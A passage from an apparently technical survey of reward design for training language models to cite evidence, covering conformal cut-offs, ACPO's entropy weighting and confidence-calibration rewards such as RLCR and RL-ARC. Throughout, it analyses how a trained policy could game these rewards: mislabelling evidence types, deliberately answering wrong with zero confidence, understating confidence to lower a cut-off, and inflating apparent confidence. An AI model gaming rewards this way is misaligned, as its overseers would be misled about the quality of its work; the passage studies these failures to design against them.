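Separate cut-offs would address the problem that a good match scores lower for a chart than for a paragraph. If $c(k)$ is the type of evidence in step $k$, LAT's similarity condition becomes

$$\min_k \left(s_k - \tau_{c(k)}\right) \ge 0$$

With cut-offs of 0.5 for text and 0.2 for charts, a wrong paragraph at 0.42 fails and a correct chart at 0.24 passes.

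This method also seems to be untested for attribution. If the policy names the type, it could call a paragraph a chart to get the lower cut-off. Having a layout parser assign the type would prevent false labels, although the policy could still stretch a box over part of a nearby chart. Each type also needs its own labeled examples, and rare types would have few.

### Conformal cut-offs

Conformal calibration sets a cut-off from labeled examples so that an error rate stays below a chosen level. To limit how often wrong evidence passes, a developer could collect $n$ pairs in which the region doesn't support the step and sort their similarities from lowest to highest. If at most a share $\alpha$ of wrong pairs should pass, the cut-off is the similarity in position

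$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and a step passes only if it scores higher. With 99 wrong pairs and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th similarity. If a new wrong pair comes from the same population, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among and around the old ones. It therefore has at most a 10% chance of landing above the 90th.

The guarantee covers only wrong evidence. If the 90th similarity is 0.46 and only 60% of good steps score higher, LAT's all-steps rule would reject many chains of good evidence. The developer now sets an error rate by hand instead of a similarity threshold, which is easier to interpret but can still make rewards too sparse.

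Researchers have used conformal cut-offs mainly to filter finished text. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove claims that score below a cut-off. For each labeled output, they find the lowest cut-off that leaves only supported claims, and they use a high quantile of these values for new outputs. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the approach to chains of reasoning. In robotics, *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) describes a system that rewords a robot's instructions only when the predicted benefit exceeds a conformal cut-off. The cut-off is meant to limit how often the system rewords an instruction that would have worked better unchanged, which is the same kind of error as accepting wrong evidence. None of these methods uses the cut-off as a training reward.

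Filtering also doesn't remove every fixed threshold. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a claim counts as correct if its factuality score reaches a fixed, task-specific value. An attribution reward would similarly need human labelers, or a judge with its own cut-off, to decide what counts as support.

Mohri and Hashimoto also point out that the guarantee is an average over inputs. If 80% of wrong pairs involve text and 20% involve charts, false-pass rates of 5% for text and 30% for charts still average 10% overall. Calibrating each type separately would give a guarantee for each.

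### When training changes the outputs

The argument about positions requires exchangeability, meaning that the new pair could have been any of the old ones. Reinforcement learning breaks this condition because a policy rewarded for passing the cut-off writes more of whatever passes, including wrong evidence with unusually high similarity. After training, the wrong pairs may be very different from the 99 in the calibration set.

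Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, explain that a conformal guarantee can hold for a fixed policy but fails if a developer uses the conformal sets to choose the policy. Their remedy starts from a safe policy $\pi_0$ with known errors and limits how far a new policy $\pi$ can depart from it. If $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\,\ell\right]$$

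Suppose 4% of the old policy's outputs contain wrong evidence that passes, and the new policy is at most three times as likely as the old one to write any given output. Then at most 12% of the new policy's outputs can contain such evidence. Prinster and colleagues use calibration data to choose the limit on this likelihood ratio and enforce it at deployment by rejecting some of the new policy's outputs.

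The limit is hard to use with long reasoning. If a policy raises the probability of every token in a 300-token response by 1%, the whole response becomes about 20 times as likely. The method also controls the finished policy, so it doesn't make the reward accurate during training.

Recalibrating throughout training is another option. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models*, do this for the clipping limits that restrict each policy update. Before every training step, they set the limits from recent changes in the probability of whole responses, with a target of 10% outside. They prove that the true share outside is at most

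$$\alpha + 2\varepsilon + 2D$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how badly the stored values represent the policies that produced them and $D$ measures how far the distribution has since drifted. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.03 and $D$ is 0.05, a target of 10% guarantees only 26%. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks was 34.1%, compared with 33.4% for a similar method with fixed limits.

Yang and colleagues can recalibrate easily because their values need no labels. To recalibrate a threshold for evidence, someone would have to label new steps from the current policy each time. Setting the threshold at a quantile of recent similarities would avoid the labelling, but it would only fix the share of steps that pass, whether or not their evidence was good.

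*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) also adjusts a threshold during training, but that threshold determines which actions an agent may take. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids the problem of a changing policy by calibrating with samples from an unchanged base model.

### ACPO's use of uncertainty

*Pinpointing Crucial Steps* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's confidence to change how much credit a step receives. In its method, ACPO, "attribution" means a step's contribution to the final answer rather than a link to a source. ACPO divides a solution into steps by looking for words such as "thus" and "however" among the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy. It measures the importance $C$ of each step by how much the step changes the model's score for the answer, much as IGPO does for searches.

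If $A$ is the rollout's ordinary advantage and $h$ is the step's entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the new advantage is

$$A' = A + \alpha\,A\,C\,w, \qquad w = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta h & \text{if } A > 0 \text{ and } C \ge \theta \\ 1 - \gamma h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An important step in a successful rollout therefore gets more credit if the policy was uncertain when writing it. The extra credit is meant to keep the policy from settling on one way of reasoning too soon. The table shows examples with $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\theta$ all set to 0.5.

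| Step | Confident ($h = 0.2$) | Uncertain ($h = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rollout, importance 0.8 | 1.44 | 1.58 |
| Successful rollout, importance 0.4 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Failed rollout, importance 0.8 | −1.36 | −1.22 |

Luo and colleagues say they penalize uncertainty in failed rollouts, but in the last row their formula gives the uncertain step the smaller penalty, because $w$ brings a negative number closer to zero.

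A second stage of training instead gives more weight to tokens the model is confident in, multiplying each token's advantage by 1 plus its probability. The factor is 1.9 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 1.1 for one with a probability of 0.1.

With a 7-billion-parameter math model, ACPO did better than GRPO on all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GRPO | ACPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 34.2 |
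| AIME 2025 | 12.9 | 16.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 64.5 | 71.9 |
| MATH-500 | 78.6 | 83.4 |

The average gain is 6.6 points, but ACPO also uses a difficulty-based curriculum and gives the model the beginnings of successful solutions to hard problems. Luo and colleagues don't report how much the entropy weight adds by itself.

ACPO separates important steps from unimportant ones with a fixed cut-off, $\theta$, and entropy only changes the size of the update on either side. In LAT, a similar weight could strengthen or weaken the credit for a step, but it wouldn't change which evidence passes the threshold.

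### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A policy can also state its confidence as a number, and training can reward it for being accurate. In RLCR, the method that Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model gives an answer and a probability $q$ that it is correct. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, an example of a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected result when the stated probability is honest. If the answer's true chance of being correct is $p$, the expected reward works out to

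$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, stating a confidence of 0.6 earns an average reward of 0.36, while stating either 1 or 0.2 earns 0.20. Stating the true probability $p$ earns $p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$, so the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that methods that reward only calibration can fail in this way. The scoring rule also has to be bounded. If logarithmic loss replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct would earn an average total reward of about −0.07, while a deliberate error stated with zero confidence would earn zero.

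The model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on questions from HotpotQA, some of which had the paragraphs needed to answer them removed. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
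| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's confidence far more accurate, with little loss of answer accuracy. Prompting the model trained for correctness to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.34, so the reward matters much more than the prompt. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's calibration error was still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

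Lee and Lee found a larger loss of accuracy. On six math benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B answered 56.9% of questions correctly after training on correctness alone and 54.8% after RLCR. With a version of Llama, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 52.1%. Their method, RL-ARC, recovered most of the loss, reaching 56.5% with Qwen and 56.7% with Llama, and had lower calibration errors than RLCR.

RL-ARC has the model report a second number, $c_r$, for its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is correct, the model is penalized for any gap between $c_r$ and its confidence in the answer, $c_a$. If the answer is wrong, it is penalized in proportion to $c_r^2$. With these penalties, the model can earn a slightly higher expected reward by reporting a $c_a$ below the true probability that its answer is correct. For example, if both penalties have a weight of 1 and the answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the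 expected reward is highest when $c_a$ is about 0.48. This push toward lower confidence may help models that are usually overconfident.

RL-ARC also trains $c_r$ without checking the reasoning, so a model that finds the right table and then misreads a figure receives the same penalty as one with no evidence. For stepwise attribution, the policy could instead output a probability $q_k$ that its evidence supports step $k$. RLCR's formula would then apply to each step, with $z_k$ as a judge's decision on whether the evidence supports it. The step rewards would need to be averaged, because summing them would reward the policy for adding easy steps. This too appears to be untested, and the policy would learn to predict the judge's decisions. If the judge accepts 80% of a certain kind of evidence but only 60% is good, the policy maximizes its expected reward by outputting 0.8.

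### A policy that sets its own standard

It would be a mistake to let the policy's stated confidence move the cut-off for its evidence. Suppose a developer decides to be lenient when the policy is unsure and sets

$$\tau(q) = 0.2 + 0.2q$$

A step with a similarity of 0.33 fails if the policy states a confidence of 0.9, which sets the cut-off at 0.38, but passes if it states 0.1. If four rollouts cite the same region for the same step and state 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, GRPO gives them advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training then teaches the policy only to state low confidence. Reversing the rule, so that high confidence lowers the cut-off, would teach the policy to state high confidence instead.

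Adding a Brier penalty doesn't solve this. If the policy states its actual confidence of 0.7, the cut-off is 0.34 and the step narrowly fails. Stating 0.65 lowers the cut-off to 0.33, so the step passes. This understatement increases the Brier penalty by an average of 0.05² = 0.0025 but adds half a point to LAT's step reward. A proper scoring rule ensures that stating the actual confidence maximizes the reward only if the stated confidence has no other effect on the reward.

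SpatialCORE reads confidence from the policy's token probabilities, so the policy can't simply write a false number. But it still has an incentive to appear confident. A poor box with a match quality of 0.2 contributes 0.06 when the policy's confidence is 0.2 and 0.18 when it is 0.9. Higher confidence adds more to a good box's contribution, which may be why training improved the link between confidence and accuracy, but it never lowers a bad box's contribution. A policy might also raise its apparent confidence by working out the coordinates in its reasoning and then copying them into the box, since copied digits are easy to predict. Sultan and colleagues don't report this behavior.

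The policy can't misreport confidence that comes from a frozen scorer, because it neither writes the confidence nor changes the scorer. SpatialCORE's detector is especially well protected because it finished scoring the reference boxes before training began. LAT's retriever is more exposed because, even if its parameters stay fixed, it scores sentences and crops that the policy chooses. Without its outcome gate, LAT reached high step scores while its answers got worse. Calibrating the retriever wouldn't prevent this unless the developer kept checking it against newly labeled steps from the current policy.
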